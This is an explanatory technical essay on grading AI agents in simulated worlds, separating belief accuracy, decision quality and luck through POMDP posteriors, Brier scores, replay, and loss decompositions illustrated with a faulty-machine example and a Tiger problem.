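# Using a simulated world's ground truth to grade an AI agent's reasoning, decisions and results separately

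## What the experimenters know, what the agent knows, and the three things to grade

An AI agent is a program that works on a task in steps. At each step it receives information and takes an action, which partly determines what information it receives next. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM). Researchers often test an agent by putting it in a simulated world, such as a forest fire on a grid, a shop with uncertain demand or a set of mock phone apps, and measuring the results.

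A result alone is weak evidence of how well an agent reasoned or decided. An agent that gets a bad result may have misread its information, read it correctly but chosen badly, or done both well and been unlucky. These are hard to tell apart outside a simulation, because nobody has all the facts or the true odds. Experimenters who build a simulated world have both, because they wrote them into the program. Those facts and odds, including any hidden from the agent, are the ground truth. Experimenters can use it to grade the agent's reasoning, decisions and results separately.

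### A world with a hidden state

Suppose an agent is in charge of a factory machine that is faulty with probability 0.3. The machine has an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is not. The agent hears the alarm sound but cannot look inside the machine. The agent can stop the machine for an inspection, which loses 4 hours of production whatever the inspector finds, or keep it running. Keeping it running loses nothing if the machine works and 10 hours if it is faulty, because a faulty machine breaks down.

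The standard formalism for such a world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with six parts. The first two are a set of states the world can be in (here faulty or working) and a set of actions (stop or run). A transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function gives the expected gain or loss from each action in each state, which in the factory is the hours lost. Instead of seeing the state, the agent receives one of a set of observations (alarm or silence), and an observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. The hidden state is the part of the world that affects results but that the agent does not observe directly.

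Kaelbling and colleagues also split the agent into two components. A state estimator takes the old belief, the last action and the new observation, and computes a new belief, which is a probability for every possible state. A policy then maps that belief to an action. Separate grading relies on this division, because one can check whether the estimator updated the belief correctly without evaluating the policy. However, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that an LLM agent goes straight from the text of its history to an action, with no explicit belief in between, so experimenters have to obtain the belief some other way.

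The belief has to be a full set of probabilities, because a best guess leaves out information the choice needs. If the chance of a fault were 0.45, the machine would probably be working, yet running it would lose 4.5 hours on average and stopping it only 4. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of controllers that take over recurring decisions from LLM agents, one controller handled failed software tests as if the most likely explanation were certain. It cost $32.79 per failure, compared with $14.16 for a controller that planned over all the probabilities.

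For the factory, the correct belief takes one line of arithmetic. Out of 1,000 such mornings, 300 begin with a faulty machine, and the alarm sounds on 240 of them. The other 700 begin with a working machine, and the alarm sounds on 140. So:

P(faulty | alarm) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

This is the exact posterior, the probability of the hidden state calculated with Bayes' rule from the agent's evidence and the world's true statistics. After a silent morning, it would be 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

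When the state can change between observations, the calculation has one more step. The estimator first applies the transition function to the old belief, then weights each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales so that the total is 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. It would recognise the third square, which is the goal, and it starts equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west. If there is no square in that direction, it stays put. It does not see the goal after the move, which rules out the third square, so its probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

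The experimenters' ground truth includes both whether this particular machine is faulty and the general statistics of machines and alarms. The exact posterior depends only on the statistics, so it is fair to hold an agent to it only if the agent has the same statistics. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in a film-rating task in *BayesBench*, a set of tests of how LLMs update beliefs. Their prompts described each type of viewer by average ratings, while their Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, so they treat the calculation as an upper bound and expect some gap.

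### Reasoning, decision and outcome come apart

The grade for reasoning compares the agent's stated belief (what it says about the hidden state, in words or as a probability) with the exact posterior, 0.63. The grade for the decision compares the agent's action with the best one available on the evidence. The evaluator finds the best action by calculating each action's expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible result times its probability. Running the machine after an alarm loses 0.63 × 10, or 6.3 hours on average, and stopping it loses 4, so the best decision is to stop. The grade for the outcome is the number of hours lost that day.

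Now suppose the machine was working all along. One agent reported 0.63 and stopped the machine, which lost 4 hours. Another agent reported 0.35. By its own estimate, running would lose only 3.5 hours on average, so it kept the machine running and lost nothing. The second agent got the better outcome, and its probability was also closer to the truth that morning. But it reasoned worse from the same alarm, and its decision was worse by 2.3 hours on average.

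An agent can also report 0.63 and run the machine anyway, which is good reasoning followed by a bad decision. Or it can report 0.45 and stop, in which case its belief is quite inaccurate but its decision is right, because the best choice changes only at 0.4. *Bellman Language Models* reports a real belief error near such a threshold. For those failed software tests, undoing a code change pays only if the chance that the change caused the failure is above 0.75. The controller undid the change in its most confident group of cases, but it was right in 72% of them. Correcting this small overconfidence, along with the rest of the controller's calibration, cut the cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16.

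An evaluator can also judge whether a decision was rational given what the agent believed, even if the belief was wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applies this test to models that can accept or decline contracts for tasks. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success.

When the experimenters know the true probabilities, they can measure separately how much time an agent loses through errors in its estimates and through its choice of moves. *Bellman Language Models* includes a simulated coding job in which every move takes a known number of minutes. A controller that computed its policy from an LLM's probability estimates needed 29.9 minutes per task, the same as a controller with the true probabilities. When an LLM picked every move itself, each task took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. Errors in the estimates added no time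 here, so the extra two or three minutes came from the step between estimating probabilities and choosing moves.

Success rates can hide a bad decision even over many runs. Chattopadhayay and Halder used a test problem called Tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Two of their LLM agents opened a door on the first turn of every game, after a single 85% reading. They succeeded in 32 of 40 games, but the expected value of opening a door at that point is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. Their actual average was −12, partly because they were unlucky and opened the tiger's door in eight games rather than the expected six. Another agent, which received the exact posterior at each step, listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door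 and succeeded in 38 games.

The case also shows why expected value is a better standard than the chance of success. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation leaders, describes the poker player's view that the correct decision is the one most likely to win, even at 51%. This rule works when a win and a loss are about the same size. In Tiger, the loss is much larger than the win, so following the rule means opening the door even though that has a lower expected value.

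Human decisions raise the same problem. A sound decision can fail by chance and an unsound one can succeed, as *Lessons from Luck* (2026) puts it, but people tend to judge by the result anyway. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, considers what an evaluator could use as an answer key for decisions. Using realised outcomes "measures the wrong thing", because the outcome depends on how the uncertainty happens to resolve. A list of correct choices would be better, but the experts needed to supply it are expensive and disagree. Helzner therefore asks only whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. In a simulated world that is simple enough, the experimenters can instead calculate the correct choices.

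### Scoring a belief against the truth or against the posterior

The most common score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The factory machine was working, so a report of 0.63 scores 0.63², or 0.40, and a report of 0.35 scores 0.12. Some researchers add up the squared differences for all the states, which gives a scale from 0 to 2 and doubles the score when there are two states.

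Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, without using the machine's actual state. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities for each state. For a report of 0.35 and the exact posterior, it is ½ × (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.28.

| Reported chance of a fault after the alarm | Distance from the posterior | Brier score if the machine works | Brier score if it is faulty | Average Brier score over many alarms |
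|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Scoring a single morning's report against the truth can favour the worse reasoner, and in this example it does so for 37% of alarms. Over many mornings, the better reasoner gets the better average score. When the posterior is p, a report of q has an average Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The squared gap is the reasoning error, and p(1 − p) is uncertainty that better reasoning can't remove. With these numbers, it takes about 47 alarms for the better reasoner's average lead to reach twice its standard error, whereas one alarm is enough to identify the better reasoner if reports are scored against the posterior.

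The part that cannot be removed is often large. In Tiger, Chattopadhayay and Halder scored the exact posteriors against the tiger's position, which the evaluator can see but the agent never can. The mean Brier score was 0.234 on the doubled scale, where a permanent 50–50 would score 0.5, and none of that 0.234 came from mistakes in reasoning. Samanta and colleagues make the same point about a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate of the chance of heads after t flips with h heads is (1 + h) / (2 + t). For a coin that lands heads three times in four, a perfect reasoner starts at 0.5 and, if the first flip is tails, correctly moves to 0.33, which is further from the true value of 0.75.

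Calibration is a property of many reports together. An agent is calibrated if, among all the occasions when it says 0.63, the event happens about 63% of the time. The agent that says 0.35 after every alarm is not calibrated, since 63% of those machines are faulty. But an agent can easily be calibrated without reasoning. One that ignores the alarm and says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the machines are faulty. The Brier score does penalize this agent, which averages 0.21 over all mornings, with or without an alarm, while the exact posterior averages 0.14.

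Scoring against the posterior seems best when someone can compute it. Of the four environments in *BayesBench*, only the coin and the film ratings have a posterior in closed form. The other two, judgments of social conflicts and medical triage, consist of natural language, and nobody has an exact formula for the probability of a patient's sentence given the illness. In worlds like these, the evaluator usually still knows the true state and can score against that instead, over enough runs for chance to average out.

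### Replay

To measure what an action achieved, we need to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that outside a simulator. For example, a patient either takes a drug or does not, and only one of the two outcomes occurs. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains that a randomised trial can estimate a drug's average effect but not its effect on any individual. A simulated world is a program, so experimenters can replay it, which means running it again with the same random events but different actions.

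A weak form of it is common. Chattopadhayay and Halder gave every agent the same list of seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator, so that each agent faced the same tigers and the same misheard noises. Moghaddasi (2026) goes further in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight simulated crews fight a spreading fire, and the experimenter can save any moment, including the crews' positions, their water and the state of the random number generator. From a saved moment, Moghaddasi replayed each of one crew's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire, using the same sixteen sets of random events for each action. Chance affects the final result much more than one crew's choice does, but when two runs share the same random events, subtracting one result from the other cancels most of that noise.

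Moghaddasi used the replays to check "critics", networks that learn to predict the team's result and to assign each action its share of the credit. The critics predicted results well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a critic assigns credit correctly. However, even 256 replays per action were too few to rank one crew's actions.

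A replay keeps the hidden state as it was. The machine was working when this morning's alarm went off, so replaying the alarm with each action shows a loss of 0 hours from running and 4 from stopping. Grading the decision by those losses would be hindsight, because the agent couldn't see that the machine was working. To grade the decision, the experimenter has to draw the hidden state afresh for each pair of runs, with a 63% chance that the machine is faulty, and average the losses. Running then loses an average of 6.3 hours and stopping loses 4, as before.

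Reusing a seed does not guarantee that two runs will have the same random events. Most generators produce a single sequence of numbers, so one extra draw changes the number that each later event gets. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later infection and recovery then gets a different number than it did without the vaccine, so the two runs diverge even though the vaccine does nothing. They fix this by computing each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, so that "Tuesday's alarm" gets the same number whatever happened on Monday.

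There is more to restore with LLM agents. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, without a live model. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised that to 68. Most mismatches were in printed text, and on database changes and test results alone, the counts were 66 and 70. But a live agent would have read that text and might have acted on it. In one case, two reconstructions had identical outputs and database rows but different random number generator states, so the same request for a password-reset code then wrote different data in each.

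## Theory: dividing a loss into missing information, wrong inference, wrong choice and luck

Errors in probability and lost hours are measured in different units, so comparing them does not show how much of a bad result came from bad reasoning. An evaluator who knows the world's true odds can convert both into a common measure of loss, then split the loss from a single run into parts that add up exactly to the total.

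Suppose each hour of lost production in the factory costs $10. Stopping the machine then costs $40, running a faulty machine costs $100, and running a working one costs nothing. The alarm has sounded, so the exact posterior probability of a fault is 0.63. (The sums below use the unrounded figure, 24/38.)

### From the clairvoyant's cost to the actual cost

The evaluator divides the loss by starting with a policy that has every advantage, removing the advantages one at a time, and recording how much the expected loss changes at each step.

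The division starts from the clairvoyant reference, a comparison policy with access to the hidden state. It stops the machine when the machine is faulty and runs it otherwise. On mornings with an alarm, this policy therefore costs $40 in 63% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $25.3.

If the policy can no longer see the machine's state but still has the exact posterior, its best choice is to stop the machine every time, which costs $40. The $14.7 increase is the value of the missing information, the expected gain from knowing the hidden state before choosing.

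The next step replaces the exact posterior with the agent's own belief, say 0.35, and the policy takes the best action for that belief. At 0.35, running the machine seems to cost $35, so the policy runs it. The true expected cost of running is $63.2, and the increase of $23.2 is the inference loss.

The next step replaces the best action for the agent's belief with the action the agent took. Any change in expected cost is the choice loss. This agent did run the machine, so its choice loss is zero.

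The last step goes from the expected cost of the action to the cost that occurred. The machine turned out to be working, so running it cost nothing instead of $63.2. The difference, −63.2, is luck, and since these are costs, a negative number is good luck. Altogether:

0 = 25.3 + 14.7 + 23.2 + 0 − 63.2

Let p be the exact posterior, q the agent's belief, s the true state and a the agent's action. Let c(a, s) be the cost of action a in state s, and C(a, p) its average over states, weighted by p. Let x and y be the actions with the lowest expected cost under p and q respectively. Let K be the clairvoyant's expected cost, which is the lowest cost in each state, averaged using p.

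| Part of the cost | Formula | Believes 0.35 and runs a working machine | Believes 0.35 and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant reference's expected cost | K | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Value of missing information | C(x, p) − K | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Inference loss | C(y, p) − C(x, p) | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Choice loss | C(a, p) − C(y, p) | 0 | −23.2 |
| Luck | c(a, s) − C(a, p) | −63.2 | 0 |
| Realised cost | c(a, s) | 0 | 40 |

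The sum is exact for any belief and any action, because each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. The value of missing information is never negative, since a policy with access to the state need not use it. Inference loss is never negative either, since x is by definition the cheapest action under p. Luck can be positive or negative but averages zero. Running after an alarm comes out $63.2 better than expected on 37% of mornings and $36.8 worse on the other 63%. Someone who could only compare average costs would need about 17 alarms before the $23.2 advantage of stopping reached twice its standard error.

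Inference loss scores beliefs by the decisions they lead to. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use the same idea in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* to study how well people read charts of uncertain data. They show that any decision problem can be used to score a stated belief, by scoring the action an ideal chooser would pick if it held that belief. The score is proper, meaning that nobody can expect to do better than by reporting the true probabilities.

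In their example, someone decides whether to salt a parking lot. The loss is 100 if the lot is unsalted and freezes, 10 if it is salted and doesn't freeze, and 0 otherwise. Salting has the lower expected loss when the chance of a freeze is above about 9%. A person who reads a forecast of 15.9% as 10.6% still salts, so the misreading adds no expected loss. A person who reads 10.6% as 4.8% leaves the lot unsalted, which adds 1.6 to the expected loss, although the misreading is about the same size. An inference loss of zero is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, and an evaluator who cares about the reasoning also needs to measure the distance between the belief and the posterior.

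### When two errors cancel

The last column of the table describes an agent that believes 0.35 but stops the machine anyway. Its choice loss is −23.2 because departing from its own belief happened to save $23.2 in expectation. By that belief, though, the agent made a mistake, since it expected running to cost $35 and stopping to cost $40, $5 more. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this second kind of loss, judged by the agent's own belief.

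Both numbers are useful, but only −23.2 belongs in the sum. If +5 replaced it, the parts would add up to $68.2, but the agent paid $40. The extra $28.2 appears because +5 comes from valuing the switch from running to stopping at a fault probability of 0.35, while every other term uses 0.63.

The separate terms therefore don't measure how much fixing each error would save. If the developers made this agent act on its beliefs and changed nothing else, it would run the machine, and its expected cost would rise from $40 to $63.2. The effect of fixing only its inference depends on why it stopped, which one run is not enough to determine. An agent that stops whenever the chance of a machine fault is above 0.3 would still stop, so the fix would save nothing. An agent that tends to pick whichever action it thinks is worse would run the machine, and its expected cost would rise by $23.2.

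The inference loss and choice loss add up to zero here, which is the right grade for the action because stopping was the best decision on the evidence. The +5 is a better measure of whether the agent acts on its beliefs. This measure is never negative, so errors can't cancel out when it is averaged over many runs.

### What missing information is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the value of information in 1966 by imagining a clairvoyant for hire. The most a decision-maker should pay is the expected gain from choosing after hearing the clairvoyant's answer instead of before. No real test can be worth more than that. In the factory, a technician who could look inside the machine after an alarm would be worth at most $14.7.

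*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves a shortcut for two states and two actions. The shortcut is to multiply the probability of each state by the extra cost of taking the wrong action in it, then take the smaller product. The machine is faulty with probability 0.63, and running a faulty machine costs $60 more than stopping it, which gives a product of about $37.90. It is working with probability 0.37, and stopping a working machine costs $40 more than running it, which gives about $14.70. Either action is wrong in one of the two states, so the best the agent can do is accept the smaller expected loss.

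Meng and colleagues also show that the value of missing information is zero exactly when a single action is best in every state the evidence leaves possible. If the alarm left open which of two parts had failed, but both failures called for stopping the machine, the agent would lose nothing by not knowing which it was. By contrast, they simulated an object whose orientation and its mirror image produce identical observed positions but call for different actions. No amount of learning removes that loss, because the observations cannot distinguish the two orientations.

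When several facts are hidden, the value of each depends on which others the agent knows. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Scaled to whole dollars, the company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $96, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $192. The company's best bid is $120, which earns $27 on average. Knowing its own cost in advance would raise the average to $28, knowing the rival bid would raise it to $54, and knowing both would raise it to $56. The two facts are therefore worth $1 and $27 separately but $29 together, which is $1 more than their sum.

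*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how LLM agents get information from people, therefore measures each hidden item in two ways. Standalone regret is how much the item matters to an agent that knows only the written records, and conditional regret is how much it matters to an agent that already knows every other hidden item. Knowing the company's own cost is worth $1 by the first measure and $2 by the second. An evaluator can calculate the total value of the missing information in such a world, but there is no unique way to divide that total among the hidden items.

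### Clairvoyant and information-matched references

Many evaluations compare an agent with a clairvoyant reference, which some papers call a privileged oracle. The gap between the two combines losses from missing information with losses from the agent's mistakes. Averaged over all mornings, with or without an alarm, the clairvoyant pays $12. The best policy for an agent that sees only the alarm costs $21.2, so even a flawless agent pays 77% more than the clairvoyant. An agent that ignores the alarm and always runs the machine pays $30. Of its $18 gap, $9.2 comes from missing information and $8.8 from its own errors.

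If two agents receive the same evidence in the same world, the value of missing information is the same for both, so comparing them with a clairvoyant reference ranks them correctly on average. Comparisons between worlds are less reliable. In a second factory with an alarm that is never wrong, an agent could waste $9.2 a morning and have the same gap from the clairvoyant reference as the flawless agent here.

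Comparing single runs is even worse because it brings back the hindsight error. When the machine is working, an agent that runs it after an alarm does exactly as well as the clairvoyant.

An information-matched reference, or fair oracle, receives only the observations that the agent receives. This removes the value of missing information from the gap. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a simulated supply-chain task, uses such a reference because a clairvoyant one cannot separate "did not know" from "knew but did not act". The remaining gap still contains inference loss and choice loss, and the evaluator needs a measure of the agent's belief to separate them. It also contains luck, unless the evaluator uses expected costs or averages over enough runs.

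The agent can also have less information than the reference even when both receive the same observations. The reference calculates the exact posterior using the rate at which the alarm sounds by mistake. If nobody told the agent that rate, part of its $23.2 inference loss is really due to missing information. Deb and Krishnan disclose a similar asymmetry in their work, where the reference has the world's true parameters and the LLM gets a qualitative description.

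A recent formula for LLM agents divides the loss differently. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, describe an agent that stores what it has learned about its environment separately from its rules for acting. They compare it with an oracle that sees the hidden condition, and split the gap in two:

excess cost = execution regret + representation regret

Execution regret is the difference between the agent's policy and the best policy that uses the same stored description of the environment. Representation regret, which better rules for acting cannot reduce, is the difference between that best policy and the oracle.

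This separation helps someone deciding which store to improve, but neither term corresponds to inference loss. Suppose the agent's notes record whether the alarm sounded. The best policy using those notes costs $21.2, so representation regret is $9.2, all of it unavoidable. If the notes leave out the alarm, the best policy is to always run the machine, which costs $30, so representation regret is $18. The formula gives only the $18 total and doesn't show that better notes would save $8.8 of it.

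Loss caused by a miscalibrated belief can also be counted as execution regret. For example, an agent might write 0.35 after every alarm and 0.05 after every silence, and run the machine both times. The best policy using those notes would treat "0.35" as a signal to stop. The agent's $8.8 loss therefore counts as execution regret, even though the agent acted sensibly on its numbers and the mistake was in the numbers themselves.

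### Charging a clairvoyant for what it should not know

For a long task, finding the best information-matched policy often takes too much computation, because the policy has to plan for every sequence of observations. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) studies a business that orders stock over ten periods. Demand follows a low, medium or high pattern, which can change and is never directly visible to the business. Finding the best policy would take about a trillion separate optimisations. It is easy to compute the best orders for a clairvoyant who knows all future demand, but the clairvoyant does better than any real policy could, by an unknown amount.

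The method lets a policy use the hidden information but adds a penalty to offset the benefit. On average, the penalty must not increase the loss of any policy that uses only the information available at the time. The policy with the hidden information then minimises its loss plus the penalty. Because it could always copy a policy that does not look ahead, the minimum it reaches, on average, is a lower bound on the expected loss of every such policy.

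In the factory, the ideal charge is the expected cost of the action minus its actual cost, which is luck with the sign reversed. A clairvoyant that runs a working machine has no actual cost that morning but pays a charge of $63.2. If it runs a faulty machine, it pays $100 and gets a refund of $36.8. Running therefore costs $63.2 in both states and stopping costs $40, so knowing the machine's state gives no advantage, and the clairvoyant stops it like everyone else. For a policy that runs the machine after every alarm without looking, the same charges and refunds average zero.

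The ideal charge depends on the value of the best policy, which the evaluator is trying to find, so in practice the charge is approximate. Without a charge, the floor is often far too low. Brown and colleagues tried an uncharged reference that sees the current demand pattern but not future sales, and its costs were well below the floors they obtained by charging. In *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, Balseiro and Brown (2019) describe the same limitation for references that know every future event, since that knowledge is quite valuable in many problems.

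A better charge can narrow the range greatly. In one case, where demand could fall and never recover, a simple ordering rule cost $111 and the charged clairvoyant, which sets the floor, cost $92. The rule ordered too much because it ignored the cost of holding unsold stock after demand fell. The charge had the same fault, so the clairvoyant could still profit from knowing when demand would drop. After Brown and colleagues corrected both, the rule cost $107.5 and the floor was $107.0.

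If an agent's expected cost in that world is $120, its avoidable loss is between $9 and $28 by the original figures and between $12.50 and $13 by the corrected ones. The method does not divide that loss between inference and choice.

### When looking is itself a decision

The factory agent makes one choice, but most agents make many, and some of their actions serve mainly to gather information. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), for example, describes InfoSeeker, which prompts an LLM to run diagnostic trials before it proposes or revises a plan. An evaluator can grade the decision whether to gather information like any other decision.

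Suppose the factory agent can pay for a second reading from the alarm, with errors independent of the first. The second reading has a 42% chance of being silent, in which case the probability of a fault falls to 0.30 and running the machine costs $30 on average. If the alarm sounds again, the probability rises to 0.87 and the agent should stop the machine, which costs $40. The average cost with the second reading is $35.80, compared with $40 for stopping at once, so the reading is worth $4.20. If the reading is priced at $3, an agent that stops the machine at once has chosen correctly between stopping and running, but loses $1.20 on average by not buying the reading.

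To extend the accounting to many steps, let b be the exact posterior given everything the agent has observed so far. V(b) is the lowest expected cost from that point to the end, and Q(b, a) is the expected cost of taking action a now and playing perfectly afterwards. The loss at each step is Q(b, a) − V(b), which the evaluator can split into inference loss and choice loss as before. Luck at each step is the immediate cost plus V at the next posterior, minus Q(b, a). Then:

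total cost = V at the start + the sum of the step losses + the sum of the luck terms

The first term, V at the start, is the expected loss of an ideal policy with the same information as the agent. Luck now includes luck in the evidence the agent receives. A misleading reading raises the expected future loss, so it counts as bad luck when it arrives, even if the loss itself occurs much later.

Each posterior has to come from the evidence that the agent itself gathered, so an information-matched reference can miss the mistake of gathering too little. In the Tiger problem, two of Chattopadhayay and Halder's agents opened a door after one reading. A reference that received the same reading and had to choose a door would have opened the same one, so the comparison would have shown no loss, even though the agents' mistake was to stop listening. A fair reference therefore needs the same opportunities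 to gather evidence, as well as the same observations up to that point.

The formula also assumes perfect play after each step, which matters when the agent is flawed. Suppose the second alarm reading costs $10. With the correct posterior, the agent should stop the machine without buying the reading. An agent whose posterior is 0.35 thinks the reading is worth $11.6 and buys it. It chooses correctly after either result, so its expected cost is $45.8, and the formula counts the purchase as an inference loss of $5.8. Yet without the reading this agent would have run the machine at an expected cost of $63.2, so the purchase lowered its expected cost by $17.4.

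A loss can also appear several steps after the error that caused it. *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots that measure how full some cups are and then pour into one of them. If someone secretly adds water after the measurement, the robot can pour into the wrong cup while following its stored belief correctly. An evaluator who looked only at the pour would find an action error. The step-by-step accounting places the loss earlier if the robot had a reason to measure again and did not, and counts it as bad luck if the robot had no such reason.

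When something makes a stored belief suspect, AquaMend compares the expected costs of measuring again, undoing earlier actions and carrying on. In the simplest case, where a new measurement settles the matter and ignoring an error costs at least as much as undoing the actions, measuring is better than undoing them at once if

cost of measuring < (1 − q) × cost of undoing

where q is the probability that the belief is wrong. With a 30% chance of error and actions that take 60 seconds to undo, a measurement is worthwhile if it takes less than 42 seconds. In 32 test scenarios, AquaMend recovered in 28, and its average loss was 21.6% lower than that of restarting the task. It showed no statistically significant advantage over an established troubleshooting method that also weighs observations against repairs.

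Outside the simplest case, AquaMend considers only one measurement at a time, which can undervalue a measurement that is useful only when followed by another. Suppose the factory alarm has sounded twice, so the probability of a fault is 0.87. One more reading is worthless by itself, because even if it is silent, the probability only falls to 0.63 and the agent would still stop the machine. But two silent readings would lower it to 0.30, and the agent would then run the machine and save $10 on average. If each reading costs 50 cents, the best plan is to take one and take another only if the first is silent, which gains 53 cents on average after paying for the readings. An evaluator who valued each reading separately would wrongly count the first one as a waste of money.

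## Theory: what choices and results alone cannot reveal

To work out how much of a loss came from inference, choice or luck, an evaluator needs to know the world's true odds and what the agent believed. Outside a simulation, an observer usually sees only what someone chose and what happened next. A simulator supplies the true odds and can show the results of options that nobody took, but it does not supply the agent's belief.

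### Judging a decision maker without a simulator

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks how much an observer without a simulator can learn. In the model, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between options, and each time an adviser recommends one. Babichenko's main example is a government and its opposition. The observer sees each recommendation and each choice, but only the result of the choice. One party knows everything the other knows, plus something that would improve its choices, and the observer wants to identify that party.

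This can be impossible if both parties simply pick what they think is best. In one example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. In a third of the rounds, both parties choose the safe option. In another third, both choose the risky one, which pays 3 four times in five. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option but the decision maker takes the safe one.

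Babichenko constructs two worlds that produce exactly this record. In one, the adviser knows more, and the risky option would have yielded an average of 2.6 in the disputed rounds. In the other, the decision maker knows more, and the average would have been 1.8. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two worlds, because nobody takes the risky option in a disputed round.

A simulated world removes this obstacle because the experimenter can replay the disputed rounds, take the risky option in each and average the results. As Babichenko notes, an observer who could see the results of both parties' choices would only have to pick the party whose choices did better.

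Without replay, the observer can still design a test that the parties try to win. Babichenko assumes that each party cares only about appearing to be the better informed one. The observer scores each round based on the two choices and the result, then averages the scores over many rounds. The decision maker wins if the average is positive, and the adviser wins if it is negative.

When both parties choose at the same time, one such score always identifies the better informed party in the long run. With two options, the decision maker gains the round's payoff if their choices match and loses it if they differ, so the decision maker tries to match the adviser and the adviser tries to avoid a match.

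Suppose one option is worth 3 and the other 1, and both parties know which is which. If the decision maker takes the better option a quarter of the time, the average score is zero whatever the adviser does. Now suppose that only the adviser knows which option is better. To keep the average at zero, the decision maker would have to take the first option 25% of the time when it is better and 75% of the time when it is worse, which is impossible without knowing which it is. The adviser can then gain at least one point per round on average. If the decision maker is better informed, it knows everything the adviser knows and can always find a mix of options that averages at least zero, which is enough to win because ties go to the decision maker.

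The test greatly reduces the payoff. A decision maker who knows which option is worth 3 still takes the other one three times in four, and so earns 1.5 on average, half of what was available. If the better option were worth 99, the decision maker would take it only 1% of the time.

Babichenko proves that no score avoids this problem. With two options, no score can both identify the better informed party and guarantee more than half of the best achievable payoff, and tossing a coin already guarantees half. In the proof, the decision maker has to randomise, with probabilities that change only gradually as the odds change. Suppose a safe option pays 100 and a risky one pays either 1 or 1,000,000. If the chance of the million is zero, the safe option is 100 times better. If the chance is 1%, the risky option is about 100 times better. To do well in both cases, the decision maker would have to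 choose the safe option nearly always in the first and the risky one nearly always in the second. A score that avoids even worse losses elsewhere cannot produce such a sharp switch, so in one of the two cases the decision maker gets only about half of the best achievable payoff.

This limit applies to scores that treat every round alike. An observer could instead test the parties only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the others. The test rounds become so rare that they have almost no effect on long-run results, yet the observer can still identify the better informed party with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

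If one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no score of this kind works in general. The matching game fails because whoever chooses second can decide whether the choices match. Any other score would have to switch which party it favours exactly where the two options become equally good. That point depends on the odds of both options, but each round shows the result of only one option.

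An exception arises when one option has a fixed, known payoff and the adviser goes first. Whenever the decision maker takes the risky option, the observer can check the adviser's recommendation by comparing the result with the known payoff. If the decision maker goes first, even this check fails. An adviser who knows that playing safe was a mistake cannot prove it, but replaying the decision with the risky option would.

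Babichenko identifies three other obstacles. First, the observer does not know how much information each party has. An observer who knew this could check whether the decision maker does as well as a fully informed party would. Experimenters can often do this in a simulated world, because they control what the agent sees. Second, the parties communicate only through their choices. The observer could fix this by also asking them for forecasts. Third, the parties never swap roles. If both had turns as the decision maker, the observer could pick the one whose decisions had better results.

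### Odd beliefs and odd preferences

Replay shows what each action would have led to, but not why the agent chose the one it did. Suppose an evaluator varies the price of stopping the factory machine after an alarm, and the agent stops it only when stopping costs less than $35. A breakdown costs $100, so the obvious explanation is that the agent believes the chance of a fault is 0.35, although the exact posterior is 0.63.

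Another explanation fits just as well. The agent may believe 0.63 but care less about money lost when the machine is faulty than about money lost when it works. For example, its training might have penalised needless stoppages more heavily than breakdowns. The table compares the two explanations when stopping costs $40.

| | Odd belief | Odd preference |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a fault | 0.35 | 0.63 |
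| Weight on each dollar lost if the machine is faulty | 1.00 | 0.55 |
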